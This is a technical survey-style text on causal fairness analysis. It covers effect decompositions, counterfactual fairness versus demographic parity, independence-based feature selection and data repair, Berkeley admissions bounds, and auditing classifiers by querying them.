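Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, applied the three-way split to deaths in hospital after admission to intensive care. Their Australian data cover 181 hospitals between 2018 and 2024, and their American data come from one large Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They treated age, sex and socioeconomic status as confounders, though the American data lack socioeconomic status. The mediators were chronic health, admission diagnosis and illness severity. The figures below are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean more deaths among minority patients.

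| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,035,890 | 38,844 |
| Minority patients | 38,736 Indigenous | 4,640 African American |
| Minority death rate minus majority death rate | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Spurious part | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect part | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct part | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The raw gaps have opposite signs in the two countries, but each of the three parts has the same sign in both. The spurious part is negative mainly because minority patients were 13.6 years younger in Australia and 6.3 years younger in Boston. The indirect part is positive because they arrived in worse chronic health and more often as unplanned admissions. An Australian official who looked only at the 0.4-point gap would miss most of the disadvantage, because minority patients' younger age offsets it.

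The direct part is puzzling because minority patients were more likely to survive than other patients of the same age, diagnosis and recorded severity. Plečko and colleagues found this only among patients admitted for medical rather than surgical reasons. They think a biological cause is unlikely because it would probably affect surgical patients too and would have to be shared by two populations with very different ancestry. They suggest instead that poor access to primary care puts minority patients into intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have caught earlier, so the minority patients there are less ill than their records indicate. Admission rates support this explanation. Indigenous Australians were 182 percent more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason but 14 percent less likely to do so for planned surgery. If the explanation is right,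 the direct part comes from which patients enter the data and is weak evidence of how intensive care units treat them.

Socioeconomic status raises the same problem as address in the loan table. Plečko and colleagues count it as a confounder because ethnicity may not affect it. If discrimination during the patients' own lives had lowered their socioeconomic status, then status would be a mediator. The harm from low status would then count toward the indirect part instead of the spurious part, and the indirect part would probably rise above 2.7 points.

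"Direct" means "not through any of the listed mediators". In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), the difference between men and women in a standard income dataset is about 19 percentage points, of which about 16 are direct. Plečko and Bareinboim analyze the pay of US government employees in 2018, when men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They estimate a direct effect of $9,980, give or take $1,049, an indirect effect of $5,126 through family status, education and type of work, and a smaller spurious effect in the opposite direction. Neither direct effect measures employers' prejudice. If men and women negotiate differently, for example, and the data don't record it, the resulting difference in pay counts as direct.

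The same split works when a classifier's prediction Ŷ replaces Y. An ordinary classifier takes its features from the world, but Plečko points out that a language model may also implicitly encode its own version of how sex relates to occupation, or race to health. His method therefore replaces the real mechanisms with the model's one at a time and measures how much each replacement changes the direct, indirect and spurious effects. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same four groups of variables and the same three effects.

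### Effects along particular paths

Someone who would let a lender consider education but not neighborhood can't treat all mediators as one group. That person needs path-specific effects, which measure the influence of S along chosen paths. According to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), Pearl introduced them in 2001, and Chiappa used them in 2019 to measure the influence of potentially discriminatory paths. They require knowing more about the causal graph than the standard fairness model does, including the arrows among the mediators.

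They also require an assumption about values that never occur together. Even the ordinary direct effect involves a hypothetical lender who treats an applicant as a minority member while the applicant's mediators stay as they would be without minority status. The formula multiplies P(y | S = 1, z, w) by P(w | S = 0, z). This is correct only if, among people with the same Z, the mediators someone would have under S = 0 are independent of how the lender would treat that person under S = 1 with the mediators held fixed. No experiment can check this assumption, because nobody can have both values of S at once. In a structural causal model, the assumption holds if the background variables of W and Y are independent, which is one reason the standard fairness model excludes hidden common causes of the two.

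The effect along some paths cannot be computed from observed data even when the complete graph is known. Suppose education affects the loan decision both directly and through the neighborhood where applicants can afford to live. An analyst wants to keep the route S → education → decision and remove S → education → neighborhood → decision. Education must then take its actual value where it affects the decision directly and its counterfactual value where it affects neighborhood. The result depends on how a person's education under one value of S is related to the same person's education under the other, and no dataset records both. This problem goes away only if the analyst keeps both routes or removes both.

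### What counterfactual fairness adds

Counterfactual fairness needs such pairs whenever the predictor uses any feature in a person's file that S affects. It concerns what would happen to someone with these particular features, which are partly a result of S, if S were different. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that with mediators, the graph and the data do not in general determine the answer, even without hidden common causes.

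They give an example about pay. S is 1 for men and 0 for women, W is performance at work, Y is pay, and U_W and U_Y are independent standard normal variables. In both models Y = S + W + U_Y, but performance follows a different equation in each:

- Model 1: W = −S + U_W
- Model 2: W = U_W for women and W = −1 − U_W for men

The two models produce the same data and would produce the same results in any experiment that set S, because U_W is as likely to be positive as negative. A woman whose performance is 1 has U_W = 1 and pay of 1 + U_Y. If she had been a man, her performance under model 1 would have been 0 and her pay 1 + 0 + U_Y, the same as before. Under model 2, her performance would have been −2 and her pay 1 − 2 + U_Y, two units lower. So pay is counterfactually fair in the first model but not in the second.

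Model 1 also shows why Plečko and Bareinboim object to counterfactual fairness. The employer pays men one unit more than women for the same performance, but women perform one unit better on average. The two effects cancel, so each woman earns what she would earn as a man. The criterion depends only on the total change for each person, so it does not detect the direct discrimination.

Kusner and colleagues accept that the structural equations are conjectures that no data can fully verify. They distinguish three levels of assumptions for building a fair predictor:

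| Level | What the predictor uses | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only recorded features that S does not affect | Which features those are |
| 2 | An unrecorded trait, estimated from the features | How the trait and S jointly affect each feature |
| 3 | What remains of each feature after subtracting the part due to S | A full equation with an added error term for each feature |

They tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex affected all of these, so neither predictor could be used at level 1. For level 2, they assumed that a trait called knowledge, independent of race and sex, also affected all three, and estimated it for each student. For level 3, they predicted exam scores and earlier grades from race and sex, then used the errors of those predictions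 as inputs. The typical error in predicting first-year grades was 0.873 with all the data, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.918 at level 3 and 0.929 at level 2. The fair predictors therefore lost little accuracy.

The experiment shows how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fair, if the model is right. Kusner and colleagues checked the ordinary predictors for unfairness by simulating students with a different race or sex, and they used the same level 2 model to do it. The scores can't confirm that the estimated trait is knowledge, or that a student would have had the same amount of it as a member of another race. The same problem affects any method that learns counterfactuals from observed data. A more flexible model may fit the records better, but fit alone can't distinguish pay model 1 from pay model 2, because both fit the records equally well.

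### Whether counterfactual fairness is just equal rates

At level 3, the errors average zero within every group by construction, so a predictor that is linear in them has the same average for each race and sex. This resembles demographic parity, a purely statistical criterion that requires Ŷ to have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly equivalent. If so, the causal modeling would achieve little more than a simple comparison of rates.

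One half of their claim is correct under an assumption about S. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, then averaging the definition over the features of people with S = s gives

P(Ŷ_s = ŷ | S = s) = P(Ŷ_{s′} = ŷ | S = s).

If S has no causes, the right side is the same for people with S = s′, so it equals P(Ŷ_{s′} = ŷ | S = s′). By consistency, the two sides then equal the observed rates P(ŷ | s) and P(ŷ | s′), and demographic parity follows. Rosenblatt and Witter guarantee the first step by requiring the hidden traits behind the predictor to be independent of S.

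Counterfactual fairness does not imply demographic parity when there is a confounder. Suppose address in the loan table is the district of birth, and a classifier rejects everyone from low-income districts and approves everyone else. Setting S does not change where anyone was born, so the classifier is counterfactually fair, but it approves 20 percent of minority applicants and 80 percent of the rest. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) makes the general point that the implication holds only for some causal graphs.

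Anyone who finds that classifier unfair can add birthplace to the list of sensitive attributes. Kusner and colleagues suggested that the list should normally include the causes of anything on it, such as a mother's race as well as her child's. Plečko and Bareinboim read this as a requirement and object that nobody can record every ancestor of S. Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed the definition, replies that it never required this and that what belongs on the list is a value judgment. The published definition supports him, since it takes the sensitive attributes as given. With this reply, however, he also concedes that counterfactual fairness by itself permits large disparities through confounders.

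The other half of the claim, that demographic parity yields counterfactual fairness, is false in a given world. Pay in model 2 has the same distribution for men and women, but it is not counterfactually fair. To argue for the claim, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor with equal rates, declare its output to be the person's hidden trait, and define a new predictor that returns that trait. The new predictor meets the definition because it does not depend on S once the trait is fixed. But calling a number a hidden trait does not mean that the person would have had the same number with a different S.

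Silva's counterexample is more general. Suppose that test scores follow a normal distribution in each group, and a predictor reports how many standard deviations a person is above the average of their own group. The predictor satisfies demographic parity. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's score under one value of S and the same person's score under the other. Someone one standard deviation above their group's average would, with a different S, be on average ρ standard deviations above the new group's average. Everyone keeps the same relative position, and the predictor is counterfactually fair, only if ρ = 1. If ρ = 0.5, the expected result is half a standard deviation above average, with wide variation around it. The data show each group's average and spread but contain no information about ρ.

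The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their papers' titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter state that they are free to choose their causal model, and they cite a 2022 result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that a predictor with equal rates may fail counterfactual fairness under a model someone else specifies. They show that any predictor with equal rates is counterfactually fair under some causal model. That is a good reason to ask where the model came from before trusting a claim of counterfactual fairness, but it doesn't make the two criteria equivalent.

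Their experiments do not settle the matter either. They report that, on the law school data and two other datasets, simple rescaling within groups was fairer, more accurate and faster than the three levels of Kusner and colleagues. But demographic parity was one of their measures, and rescaling produces it by design. Their version of level 1 also used every feature except race and sex, including those that race and sex affect, which Silva calls the opposite of the original method.

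*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of Berkeley without confounding, and concludes that a valid test of demographic parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness in that model. An auditor could therefore reject counterfactual fairness from admission rates of 45 percent for men and 30 percent for women, without structural equations, but equal rates would not be enough to establish it. The rejection does not show whether the committees were unfair, because the criterion counts applicants' choice of department against the university. The path-dependent version, which keeps each applicant's department fixed, could still hold with the same 15-point gap, so comparing overall rates cannot test it.

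## Testing fairness by conditional independence when the graph is unknown

Comparing admission rates within each department, rather than overall, can sometimes test the path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness. Several researchers have generalized this idea by looking for a conditional independence in the data that would guarantee fairness under any causal graph that fits their assumptions. The analyst still has to decide which attributes are admissible, but does not have to draw a graph and compute P(ŷ | do(s)) from it.

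### From interventions to independence

Salimi and colleagues start from the theorem given in the first section: a decision is justifiably fair if every directed path from S to it passes through an admissible attribute. They also prove the converse. Suppose some directed path avoids all the admissible attributes. Fix every variable off that path by intervention, which leaves a chain of arrows from S to the decision. Changing S then changes the decision unless the effects along the chain cancel, and Salimi and colleagues assume faithfulness to exclude that. (Strictly, the proof needs the effects not to cancel after the intervention, whereas faithfulness is normally an assumption about the observational distribution.)

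Nobody can see paths in a dataset, but one can test for independence. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, use conditional mutual information, which measures how much S reveals about the prediction Ŷ among people with the same admissible attributes:

I(Ŷ; S | A) = Σ_a P(a) Σ_{ŷ,s} P(ŷ, s | a) log [ P(ŷ, s | a) / (P(ŷ | a) P(s | a)) ].

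This is zero exactly when Ŷ and S are independent within every such group of people. Galhotra and colleagues state without proof that zero is enough for fairness. Under faithfulness, the proof is short:

1. If I(Ŷ; S | A) = 0, then Ŷ and S are independent given A.
2. By faithfulness, A blocks every path between S and Ŷ in the graph.
3. A directed path has no colliders, so A can block it only by containing one of the variables along it.
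4. Every directed path from S to Ŷ therefore passes through an admissible attribute, and the theorem implies that Ŷ is justifiably fair.

The test also needs overlap. A department with no female applicants adds nothing to the sum, however its committee would have treated a woman.

Salimi and colleagues use a stricter condition. They require the outcome Y in the training data to be jointly independent of S and X given the admissible attributes A, where X is all the features that are not admissible. The predictions of a "reasonable" classifier, one that reproduces the outcome rates in its training data, then depend only on A, so S can influence them only through admissible attributes. With overlap, this argument does not require faithfulness.

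### Two colleges

Salimi and colleagues illustrate the difference between overall and within-group comparisons with two invented colleges. In College I, both departments admit applicants on the basis of their hobbies, and hobbies match sex exactly. The following counts reproduce their admission rates, assuming 100 applicants of each sex:

| College I | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
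| Department A | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Department B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Whole college | 32 of 100 (32%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

Most applicants of each sex choose the department that usually rejects them, so men and women have equal overall admission rates, and the total effect of sex is also zero. But if everyone applied to department A, it would admit 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women, so the college is not justifiably fair with department as the admissible attribute. The mutual-information test detects this, giving a value of 0.13 (using natural logarithms).

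In College II, described in the first section, both departments admit exactly the qualified applicants, but women do worse in each because department is a collider. The mutual information is 0.03, so the college fails the test even though it is justifiably fair.

If the records include qualification, an analyst can add it to the admissible attributes, and College II then passes the test. If the records omit it, the same admission rates could come from a college where everyone is equally qualified and both committees hold women to a higher standard. A failed test is therefore a reason to look for unrecorded differences between applicants before concluding that a process is unfair.

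### What faithfulness rules out

An unfair process can also pass the test. Suppose half of each sex is qualified, half of each sex applies to each department, and neither department ever admits an unqualified applicant.

| | Women in A | Men in A | Women in B | Men in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are qualified | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of the qualified whom the department admits | 50% | 80% | 100% | 40% |
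| Observed admission rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Admission rate if everyone applied there | 25% | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Department A discriminates against qualified women and department B against qualified men. But qualified women mostly apply to A, which exactly offsets the discrimination in both departments. The observed admission rates for men and women are therefore equal in each department, so I(Y; S | D) is zero, where D is the department. Sex still affects admission directly, as the last row shows.

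Faithfulness excludes this case because the independence comes from the particular numbers rather than from a missing arrow. If department A admitted 82 percent of its qualified men instead of 80, the observed rate for men there would be 41 percent, and the difference would be detectable in a large enough dataset. The usual defense of faithfulness is that numbers chosen at random almost never balance exactly.

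That defense is weaker than it sounds. With 500 applicants of each sex in a department, the standard error of the gap between two admission rates near 40 percent is about 3 percentage points. A dataset of that size could not distinguish 40 percent from 41, so an approximate balance would pass the test as easily as an exact one. A university can also create this balance on purpose by telling every department to admit the same proportion of men and women. Its departments could then pass the test while holding men and women to different standards.

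Salimi and colleagues' stricter condition detects the problem if qualification is in the data and is not an admissible attribute, because admission depends on qualification within each department. If qualification is missing from the data, the condition holds. A classifier trained on sex and department would then learn a chance of admission of 40 percent for department A and 20 percent for department B, regardless of sex. The classifier is justifiably fair, although the committees whose decisions it learned from are not.

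So the test can establish more about a classifier than about the people who made the recorded decisions. A committee may respond to things that nobody recorded, whereas a classifier responds only to its inputs. (This assumes that the classifier keeps the rule it learned when someone changes those inputs.)

### Repairing the training data

Salimi and colleagues built Capuchin, a system that changes the training data until Y is independent of S and X given A. In *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, three of them (Salimi, Howe and Suciu, 2019) describe this as intervening on the data because one has no control over the causal graph.

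The simplest repair leaves the distribution of outcomes at each value of A unchanged, does the same for S and X, and combines the two as if they were independent:

P′(y, s, x, a) = P(y, a) P(s, x, a) / P(a).

Department A in College I admits 32 of its 100 applicants. In the repaired data, its admission rate is 32 percent for both sexes, or 25.6 of the 80 women and 6.4 of the 20 men. Another version of the repair adds and deletes as few records as possible. Finding the smallest such change is computationally hard in general, so Capuchin uses a solver for logical constraints.

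A repair removes whatever the test counts as discrimination, even when the test is wrong. In College II, the repair would give both sexes an admission rate of 83 percent in department A and 36 percent in department B. Because more women apply to A, the college would admit 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men in the repaired data, although it actually admitted half of each.

Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on Adult, a dataset of about 48,000 people used to predict whether someone has a high income. The sensitive attribute was sex. They treated education, occupation, age and working hours as admissible, but not marital status. Adult records household income for married people and includes more married men than married women, so marital status accounts for part of the income gap between the sexes.

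Salimi and colleagues measured discrimination with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a favorable prediction for men and women with the same admissible attributes. A partial repair removed almost half of the discrimination and reduced accuracy by only 1 percent. Repairing the data reduced discrimination about as much as removing sex and marital status from it, with much higher accuracy. They attribute the extra accuracy to the repairs enforcing independence only approximately. Some of it may therefore have come from the associations that the repairs were meant to remove.

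Their other dataset covered about 7,000 defendants whom COMPAS had scored. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled 44.9 percent of the Black defendants high risk, compared with 23.5 percent of the white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants labeled high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Salimi and colleagues explain that these two kinds of equality conflict when the groups reoffend at different rates, and that neither is causal.

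Capuchin's measure instead compares defendants with the same number of prior convictions and the same severity of charge. Among these defendants, the odds that a white defendant reoffended were 0.7 to 0.9 times those of a Black defendant (95 percent confidence interval), but the odds that COMPAS rated a white defendant high risk were 0.3 to 0.5 times as high. Salimi and colleagues conclude that COMPAS overestimated the odds for Black defendants by a factor of about two and that its scores are "highly racially biased."

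The comparison shows that prior convictions and charges do not explain the difference in scores, but it does not isolate a direct effect of race. Prior convictions are probably a collider, since they depend on both a person's behavior and how heavily the police patrol the neighborhood. Black and white defendants with the same number of convictions may therefore behave differently on average. COMPAS may also have used information that is not in the dataset.

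Repairing data to equalize overall rates can do harm too. Salimi and colleagues used a simplified version of the COMPAS data to test two earlier methods that do this. Both narrowed the overall gap between the races but increased racial differences among defendants with the same convictions and charges, this time to the disadvantage of white defendants. Some of these differences were not statistically significant.

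### Selecting features with SeqSel and GrpSel

Galhotra and colleagues leave the records unchanged and choose which features the classifier may use. Their algorithm, SeqSel, starts with the admissible attributes and considers the other features in two phases.

1. For each feature, look for some subset of A, possibly the empty one, given which the feature is independent of S. If there is one, keep the feature.
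2. For each feature that failed, test whether it is independent of Y given A and all the features kept so far in phase 1. If it is, keep it too.
3. Train the classifier on A and the features kept in both phases.

Suppose a lender treats the length of a loan as admissible and wants to know whether it may also use payment record, loan amount, newspaper subscriptions and postcode. S affects loan length, subscriptions and postcode, while loan amount depends only on loan length and chance. Past approvals depended only on loan length and payment record. In phase 1, SeqSel keeps payment record because it is independent of S, and loan amount because it is independent of S among loans of the same length. Subscriptions and postcode fail phase 1 but pass phase 2, because they add no information about approval once loan length and payment record are known.

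If past approvals had also depended on postcode, both features would fail phase 2. Postcode would fail because it affects approval, and subscriptions because they indicate S, which is correlated with approval through postcode.

Phase 1 tries different subsets of A because an admissible attribute can be a collider. In College II, qualification is independent of sex overall but not within departments, so SeqSel keeps it. A classifier trained on department and qualification would admit exactly the qualified applicants, so it would be fair, but it would fail the mutual-information test as the college does.

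SeqSel still rejects some harmless features. Suppose income affects both the length and the amount of a loan. Loan amount is then correlated with S through loan length. Comparing only loans of the same length does not remove the correlation, because S and income both affect loan length, which makes it a collider. If the length were fixed by intervention, though, S would have no effect on the amount. Galhotra and colleagues write that identifying such features requires data from interventions.

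Phase 2 has a more serious weakness. The features it keeps may carry information about S, and they are safe only if the classifier ignores them. An ideal classifier would, because these features add nothing to its predictions. But Galhotra and colleagues found that many of them contributed to the predictions of the classifiers they trained, and suggest that practical classifiers can use them to predict better. If a classifier does use them, their proof of fairness no longer applies.

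Both phases also keep a feature whenever a test fails to find a dependence, which happens more often with little data. Suppose 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of another live in a certain district, and the data contain 100 people from each group. At the 1 percent significance level that Galhotra and colleagues used by default, a test would miss this difference about seven times out of eight.

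GrpSel, a faster version, tests features in groups:

1. Test whether all the features together are independent of S given some subset of A. If they are, keep them all.
2. If not, split them at random into two halves and repeat the test on each half, down to single features.
3. Do the same for the second phase, with Y in place of S.

When few features depend on S, testing in groups takes far fewer tests and so produces fewer false alarms. In a simulation with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 features that were independent of S, while GrpSel wrongly dropped fewer than five. But testing in groups could also make it more likely that a feature that depends on S is wrongly kept, because one weak proxy is harder to detect among hundreds of unrelated features.

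SeqSel and GrpSel also rely on faithfulness. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ = S xor X₁, which is 1 if S and X₁ differ and 0 otherwise. Each is independent of S, but together they determine it, since S is 1 exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ. SeqSel tests them separately and keeps both. GrpSel finds that the pair depends on S, splits it, finds that each half passes, and also keeps both. A classifier could then recover everyone's S and use it to discriminate. Faithfulness excludes this example because S affects X₂ and so should be correlated with it. Real features seldom behave like this by chance, but exact relationships can arise when software creates new features by combining old ones, as Galhotra and colleagues did in their experiments.

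They tested both algorithms on several datasets, including Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and COMPAS, with race:

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information of S and the recorded outcome, given A | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mutual information of S and GrpSel's predictions, given A | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Independence tests that SeqSel needed | 125 | 257 |
| Independence tests that GrpSel needed | 23 | 83 |

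Across the datasets, classifiers trained on every feature were the most accurate and the least fair, and those trained only on admissible attributes were fairer but much less accurate. SeqSel and GrpSel came close to the accuracy of the former and the fairness of the latter. On Adult, however, a third of the original dependence on sex remained. When Galhotra and colleagues altered the test data so that S affected the outcome differently, classifiers trained on the selected features stayed fair, whereas earlier methods that modify training data became up to 15 percent less fair. (Fairness here meant equal true and false positive rates.)

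Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) objected that there are no clear criteria for choosing admissible attributes, and that the same feature can count as fair or unfair depending on the choice. Their algorithm, FairCFS, doesn't require a list of admissible attributes. It uses the Markov blanket of a variable, which is a set of variables such that, given their values, the variable is independent of all the others. FairCFS keeps the features in the blanket of Y that are independent of S given some or all of the blanket of S.

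By definition, every variable outside the blanket of S passes this test. Suppose S affects postcode, postcode affects credit score, and credit score affects loan approval. Credit score is outside the blanket of S, so FairCFS keeps it, although setting S to another value would change people's postcodes and therefore their credit scores. In effect, the algorithm treats postcode as admissible without requiring anyone to judge whether it is.

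Ling and colleagues describe FairCFS as comparable in accuracy to other methods. On six of their seven datasets, its accuracy was within about 3 percentage points of that of methods that ignore fairness. On COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute, its accuracy was 57 percent, compared with about 68 percent for those methods.

### Testing the Berkeley decisions

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* asks what such tests can establish about the committees themselves. It first assumes that sex, department and admission have no hidden common causes. Four definitions of fairness then lead to the same test:

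- the graph has no arrow from sex to admission;
- no applicant's result in a given department would change if their sex were different;
- if everyone applied to the same department, it would admit men and women at the same rate;
- the observed admission rates for men and women are equal within each department.

These four claims about Berkeley are different, but the paper proves that they allow exactly the same observational distributions. If the rates within departments differ by more than chance would explain, all four claims are false. If they don't, only the claim about observed rates has support. For example, the earlier rule under which a hidden coin decides which sex to admit would pass this test.

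The paper interprets the 1975 analysis by Bickel and colleagues as an independence test that found too little evidence of unfairness. However, in department A, one of the six largest, the admission rate for women was 20 points higher than for men, a gap of about four standard errors. If there were no hidden common causes, that department favored women, but some unrecorded trait may have affected both where people applied and whether they got in.

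The statistician William Kruskal raised this kind of objection to Bickel in the 1970s, using state of residence as his example. The 2025 paper therefore goes on to allow any hidden common cause of department and admission. Equal treatment then no longer implies equal rates within departments, but it still limits the data. Take any department d:

1. The men who applied to d and got in are only some of the men who would get in if everyone applied there. So P(D = d, Y = 1 | men) is at most P(Y = 1 | do(men), do(d)).
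2. In the same way, P(D = d, Y = 0 | women) is at most P(Y = 0 | do(women), do(d)).
3. If d would admit men and women at the same rate when everyone applied there, the two upper limits add up to 1.

Therefore

P(D = d, Y = 1 | men) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | women) ≤ 1,

and the same holds with men and women exchanged. Pearl derived these instrumental-variable inequalities in 1995. They apply when one variable affects an outcome only through another, as sex would if it affected admission only through department.

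Suppose 90 percent of each sex apply to department A, which admits 80 percent of its male applicants and 20 percent of its female applicants. Then 72 percent of all men apply to A and are admitted, and 72 percent of all women apply to A and are rejected. These shares sum to 1.44, which violates the inequality. If everyone applied to A, it would admit at least 72 percent of men and at most 28 percent of women, whatever hidden traits the applicants have. The violation therefore establishes a direct effect of sex on admission, provided that sex has no hidden common cause with department or admission and the data have no selection bias.

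The paper also proves that whenever the data satisfy the inequalities, some model without an arrow from sex to admission could have produced them. Passing the test therefore does not establish that sex had no direct effect on admission, and the paper calls fairness "undecidable" in this case.

Berkeley's six largest departments passed the test. The paper drew a million sets of admission probabilities from the range that the data make plausible, and none violated the inequalities. But with applicants spread over six departments, the test could not have detected discrimination, however strong. The sum for a department can never exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did. This total is highest for department C, which received 12 percent of the men's applications and 32 percent of the women's. Even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its sum would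 have been only 0.44.

The paper also examines 5,239 PhD students at a large Dutch university between 2011 and 2021. The university awarded a cum laude distinction to 6.57 percent of the men and 3.68 percent of the women, and the gap remained within academic fields. If field and distinction have no hidden common cause, the independence test implies that the awards were unfair. If such a cause is possible, fairness is undecidable again. Because distinctions are rare, violating the inequalities would have required more than 93 percent of one sex to be in a single field.

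## What can be learned by querying a trained classifier

The Dutch university cannot judge the same students again with their sex changed. An auditor can do something close to this with a trained classifier by running the same file twice, once with S = 0 and once with S = 1, and comparing the outputs. The experiment is easy to run and needs no causal graph, but it shows only how the classifier responds to S itself, not how S affected the rest of the file.

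### The model and the world

In this section, X stands for all of a classifier's inputs other than S, admissible or not. The interventional distribution of the prediction is then

P(ŷ | do(s)) = Σ_x P(ŷ | x, s) P(x | do(s)).

We derive this by dividing the population by the features people would have after the intervention, which gives Σ_x P(ŷ | x, do(s)) P(x | do(s)). A classifier computes its output only from x, s, and perhaps a random number of its own. How a person came to have those values doesn't affect the output, so P(ŷ | x, do(s)) equals P(ŷ | x, s).

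The first factor describes the model, and an auditor can measure it by running the classifier. The second is the share of people in the population who would have features x if everyone had S = s. Estimating it raises all the problems described in the earlier sections.

Suppose a lender's classifier has postcode as its only input. It approves 70 percent of applicants from one postcode and 30 percent of those from another. If everyone had S = 0, 80 percent of people would live in the favorable postcode, and if everyone had S = 1, 30 percent would. Then

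- P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62
- P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

The total effect is −0.20. The classifier does not use S, so changing S in the file does not change its output. All of the effect comes from the second factor. If the groups lived in different postcodes only because of where earlier generations settled, setting S at birth would not move anyone, and the same classifier would have a total effect of zero. Querying the classifier cannot distinguish these two cases, but it does show that the total effect can never exceed 0.4 in either direction, because the classifier's highest and lowest approval rates differ by 0.4.

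Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use separate symbols for a person's true features and the algorithm's inputs to avoid confusing the two. The inputs are normally copies of the features, but an auditor can overwrite an input without changing the person, and so doesn't need to know how the features affect one another. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) makes the same distinction and notes that a variable can have no effect as an input but still affect the prediction through other variables in the world, as S does through postcode.

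Some fairness tests overlook the distinction. In *Testing for Causal Fairness*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) use do(·) to mean replacing the sensitive input while keeping the other inputs the same, and they call a model counterfactually fair if this leaves its output distribution unchanged. The postcode classifier passes that test. It could fail under the definition of Kusner and colleagues, because a different S could also have changed the applicant's postcode.

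Querying a classifier can also make a fair premium look discriminatory. In the earlier insurance example, where S is race and X is a taste for red cars, the fair premium depends on X − S. Changing only the input S from 1 to 0 raises the premium. But if the driver's race had been different, X would have been different too, and the premium would have stayed the same.

What the auditor can measure well is the direct effect of S on the prediction. Write f(x, s) for the classifier's approval rate at inputs x and s. Running it on the files of actual applicants with S = 0, first unchanged and then with S set to 1, gives

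Σ_x [f(x, 1) − f(x, 0)] P(x | S = 0).

This is the direct effect from the standard fairness model, with Ŷ as the outcome. Estimating it for a human decision required assuming that no hidden cause affects both the mediators and the outcome. But a classifier has no hidden inputs, and the auditor can query f even for combinations of x and s that never occur in the records.

Software that explains predictions can also make it hard to distinguish a classifier's use of S from the association between S and other inputs. Shapley values divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. They are computed by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. At each step, the software must fill in values for the inputs not yet added. Suppose S and postcode are each 0 or 1 and always match, half the population has each value, and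 the classifier outputs the postcode. For a person with both equal to 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. If the software draws the missing postcode from people with the same S, the Shapley value for S is 0.25, although the classifier ignores S. If it draws postcode from the whole population, the value is zero for S and 0.5 for postcode. Janzing and colleagues argue for the second method, because only it corresponds to an intervention on the inputs. The zero for S correctly describes the classifier, but it doesn't measure how S affects postcode.

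### Assumptions that connect the training data to the classifier

Often an analyst has the training data but not the final classifier, and wants to know whether any classifier trained on those data will be fair. The methods in the previous section rely on three assumptions for this:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stable mechanism | The classifier applies the same rule to the same inputs after an intervention | The lender retrains it |
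| Bayes optimality | Its predicted probabilities equal the true ones, P(y given the inputs) | The model is too simple for the data |
| Reasonable classifier | Its predicted probabilities are close to the true ones | The lender adjusts the predictions to meet a target |

Galhotra and colleagues make the first two assumptions. Assuming a stable mechanism is safe for a program that nobody changes, but less safe over several years. If a policy moved minority applicants into better postcodes and the lender then retrained its model on the new applicants, the model might weight postcode differently. The formula with the old f would then predict the wrong effect.

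Bayes optimality matters for features that carry information about S but add nothing to an ideal prediction. Suppose past approvals depended only on loan length and were highest for medium-length loans, but the lender fits a model that is linear in loan length. If most applicants for medium-length loans live in one district, postcode improves the poor fit, and the model will use it. S can then affect the predictions through postcode, although postcode had no influence on the past approvals. Galhotra and colleagues point out that their other group of selected features, the ones independent of S, is safe for any classifier, even one that fits poorly, provided the independence tests were right.

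Salimi and colleagues require only that the classifier be "reasonable". They explain that if a classifier imposes a distribution of outcomes fixed in advance, instead of learning one from the data, the data cannot support any claim about its fairness. But they do not define how closely a classifier's predictions must match the data. Suppose past approvals at a certain income were 50 percent in every postcode. A classifier that is never wrong by more than 2 percentage points could still predict 52 percent in one postcode and 48 percent in another.

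A small gap in predicted probabilities can become much larger when someone turns them into decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a company that used to hire 51 percent of male applicants and 49 percent of female applicants. The company trains a model on these records, with sex as the only input, and the model predicts these rates exactly. If the company then hires everyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least one half, it hires every man and no women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

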